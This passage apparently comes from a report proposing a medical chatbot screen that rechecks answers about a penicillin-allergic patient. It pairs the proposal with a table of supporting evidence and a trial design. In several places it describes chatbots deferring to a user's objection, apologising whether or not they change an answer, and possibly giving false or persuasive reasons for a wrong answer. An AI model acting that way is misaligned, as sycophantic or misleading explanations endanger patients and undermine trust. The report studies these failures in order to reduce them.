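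The chatbot then works through the question from scratch, with its reasoning mode on and no tight limit on length. Its new reply opens with "Changed" or "Not changed", then gives the reason. In this case, it would tell her not to take amoxicillin until a doctor or pharmacist has checked her allergy, because amoxicillin is a penicillin and the first answer didn't account for her rash. It wouldn't open with an apology, since models often apologise whether or not they change their answer. If she had pressed the button after a correct answer, she would see "Not changed" and the facts that support that answer.

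The screen gives a reason she can check, "Changed because amoxicillin is a penicillin," and opens the leaflet at its allergy section so that she can look it up. If the reason were "Changed because you raised a concern," she would learn only that the chatbot had deferred to her. A button next to the leaflet calls a pharmacist.

| Element | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Link beside the first answer | Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% in the experiment by Kim and colleagues | Tested with users, on general-knowledge questions |
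| Button that asks for evidence without naming a rival answer | Scripted challenges to models, and the list of follow-ups that 16 people tried | Wording partly tested on models; button untested |
| Box for extra facts | Models corrected many errors when given a sentence containing the right answer | Tested on models; untested with users |
| Recheck at full length | Longer replies helped a small model correct itself, and reasoning helped stronger models resist wrong answers | Tested on models; untested with users |
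| "Changed" or "Not changed", with the reason | None of the experiments above | Untested |
| Leaflet opened at the relevant section | People who opened links caught more errors, but they had chosen to open them | Partly tested |
| Button to call a pharmacist | Martha's Rule, by analogy | Untested |
| The whole screen | None of the experiments above | Untested |

The status line could do harm if the chatbot gave a false reason for a change, or a persuasive one for keeping a wrong answer. Explanations made people agree with wrong answers in several of these studies, so a trial would have to compare the screen with and without the reason. It would also have to include questions where the first answer was right, to measure how often the recheck changed it to a wrong one.

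The screen also depends on the patient pressing the button, and most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link. For prescriptions, the chatbot could run the recheck itself before showing any answer. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that the system run extra checks on the parts of an answer that users are likely to scrutinise least. In an automatic recheck, there is no user objection for the chatbot to give in to, but the recheck would still have to correct more wrong answers than the number of right answers it makes wrong. A developer could measure this before release by testing the recheck on medical questions with known answers.
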